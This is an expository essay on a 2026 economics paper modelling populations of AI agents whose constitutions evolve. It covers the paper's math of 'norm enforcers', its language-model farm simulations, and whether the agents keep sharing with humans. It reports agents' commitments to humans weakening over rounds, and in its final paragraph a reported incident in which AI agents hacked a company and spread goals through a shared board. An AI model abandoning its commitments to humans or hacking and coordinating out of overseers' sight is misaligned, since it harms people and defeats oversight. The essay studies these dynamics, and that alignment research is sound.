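In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) studies a population of AI agents whose principles change, unlike the fixed programs in *α-Rank*, and asks whether they would keep looking after humans. In his model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. They meet in pairs to make beer, and either partner can refuse. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in taking over vacant farms, so agents that give more to humans expand more slowly.

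Plain altruists, who share with humans and trade with everyone, lose to selfish agents. Altruists who refuse to trade with selfish agents can resist them. But agents who share without refusing anyone can then spread at no disadvantage, much as cooperators replace punishers in the public goods game, and this allows selfish agents to invade again. Chassang prevents this with a recursive rule, under which agents refuse any partner who lacks a rule like their own. Agents with this rule trade only with each other, so a few mutants of any kind find almost nobody to trade with. Chassang calls these agents norm enforcers and proves that, in an infinite population, they resist every sufficiently small invasion.

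Now take a finite population of $N$ farms, of which $j$ belong to enforcers and the rest to selfish agents. Enforcers give humans a fraction $s$ of their beer and refuse selfish partners. One randomly chosen farm at a time becomes vacant and goes to an enforcer or a selfish agent in proportion to their total investment. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability $j/N$ and invests $1-s$ of the beer. A selfish agent finds one with probability $(N-j)/N$ and invests it all. The ratio of the chances of losing and gaining an enforcer is then the ratio of the two average investments:

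$$\gamma_j=\frac{T_j^-}{T_j^+}=\frac{N-j}{(1-s)\,j}.$$

Over all mixed states, the factors $N-j$ and $j$ run through the same numbers and cancel. What remains is $\prod_j\gamma_j=(1-s)^{-(N-1)}$, and the two-strategy formula $\lambda=1/(1+\prod_j\gamma_j)$ gives the enforcers' long-run share:

$$\lambda_E=\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}.$$

| Share given to humans | 5 farms | 50 farms |
| --- | --- | --- |
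| 1% | 49% | 38% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.9% | $1.8\times10^{-13}$% |

With 50 farms and $s=0.5$, a lone selfish agent takes over from enforcers about once in 425 million attempts, so enforcers resist invasion. But a lone enforcer takes over from selfish agents only once in $2\times10^{23}$ attempts. As in the stag hunt, both states are stable, but the selfish state is much harder to leave. Enforcers invest only half of what they produce, so they need two thirds of the farms to gain the advantage, while selfish agents need only a third.

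### Enforcing only from a majority

Chassang's remedy is to make enforcement depend on how common the enforcers are. His pragmatic enforcers behave like selfish agents while they are few. Once their share of the population reaches a threshold $p_E$, they refuse to trade with anyone else. At a second threshold, $\underline p$, they begin to share with humans, gradually raising the amount to a fraction $\bar s$.

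When the pragmatic agents' share of the population, $p$, is below $p_E$, pragmatic and selfish agents invest the same amount, so $\gamma_j=1$. Above $p_E$, pragmatic agents trade only with each other. If $p\ge\tfrac12$, they find partners at least as often as selfish agents do, so $\gamma_j\le1$. Once they share, they still invest at least as much as selfish agents if $(1-\bar s)p\ge1-p$, or equivalently $p\ge1/(2-\bar s)$, which is two thirds when $\bar s=0.5$. So if $\underline p\ge p_E\ge\tfrac12$ and $\underline p\ge1/(2-\bar s)$, no $\gamma_j$ exceeds 1. Their product is then at most 1, and the pragmatic state has a long-run share of at least one half for any number of farms.

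One half is only a lower bound. Chassang's numerical examples use thresholds of 0.5 for refusing, 0.85 for starting to share and 0.95 for sharing fully, with $\bar s=0.5$. With these values and two types of agent, the formula implies that pragmatic enforcers dominate 86 per cent of the time with five farms and almost all of the time with fifty. A lone pragmatic agent in a selfish population of 50 takes over about one time in 29, compared with one in 50 for a neutral mutant, because it gives nothing away until its type is common. However, humans also get nothing from pragmatic agents until then.

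The guarantee assumes that pragmatic agents turn selfish as often as selfish agents turn pragmatic. If they turn selfish ten times as often, the guaranteed share falls from 50 to 9 per cent. In the example with fifty farms, selection easily outweighs this bias, but with five farms the pragmatic share would fall from 86 to 38 per cent.

### The simulation with language models

Chassang also ran the farming economy with language models in charge of the farms. Each farm has a constitution, a list of up to ten principles in plain English, which the model reads before every decision. Agents can see the principles of a potential trading partner. There were 100 farms, and each run lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs per treatment. At the start of a run all farms had the same constitution:

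- Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans.
- Altruistic enforcers also reject partners who don't commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
- Norm enforcers also reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners in the same way.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers return half if their partner commits to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. They apply all their trading restrictions only if the population returned more than 40 per cent of its beer in the last round.

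The alignment share is the percentage of beer that goes to humans. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making the decisions, the results were:

| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
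| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers returned a larger share than altruistic enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers turned down about as many trades as norm enforcers but still delivered about a quarter more beer to humans than either other group (p-values of about 5 per cent). The order of the four alignment shares was the same in ten runs per treatment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one of two versions norm enforcers did slightly worse than altruistic enforcers.

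None of the constitutions lasted. By the final 20 rounds, the alignment share had fallen to about 6 per cent in the first three treatments. It also declined among pragmatic enforcers but stayed higher throughout. Most agents did not become purely selfish, but their commitments to humans weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grow best.

### Does the theorem explain the runs?

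The simulation is far from the limit of rare mutation. In each round, 40 farms change hands, and each farm has a 25 per cent chance that the model rewrites one of its ten slots for principles from scratch, so there are about 25 rewrites for every 40 replacements. A tenth of these rewrites affect the slot with the rule on sharing, which amounts to 0.06 per replacement. For a coordination game with 100 players, Wu and colleagues' bound requires a rate well below 0.002. The model also revises every constitution in every round.

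If mutation were rare, the norm enforcers should not have collapsed. With 100 farms, one replacement at a time and half the beer going to humans, a lone selfish agent would take over less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts. A population that starts with enforcers would therefore almost certainly still consist of enforcers after 100 rounds, even though their long-run share is practically zero. The formula for $\lambda_E$ can't explain the decline in the simulation. Frequent rewriting is a better explanation because it can weaken many constitutions at once, so each change doesn't have to spread from a single farm. Rewriting probably also weakens principles more often than it restores them, since, as Chassang notes, there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

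The runs do support the theory's practical advice that agents should enforce and share less strictly when they are outnumbered, but the match is loose. In the simulation, agents with the pragmatic constitution never stop sharing, and they react to their partner and to average sharing instead of counting their own kind. Chassang's calculation links theory and simulation more closely. It solves the full chain at mutation rates from 0.001 to 0.1 for 30 farms, of which 12 change hands at a time, with selfish agents, plain altruists and one type of enforcer. Pragmatic enforcers remain much more robust than the other two types.

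Any enforcement depends on agents seeing each other's principles. Chassang acknowledges that a published constitution doesn't prove that an agent follows it in every decision, and suggests that agents could judge each other by past choices instead. His model also assumes that successful agents copy themselves in full. But he cites reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and passed on goals and techniques through a shared message board, without evidence that they made full copies of themselves. A model of that process would have to track ideas that spread separately, and a homogeneous population of agents might no longer be the natural starting point.
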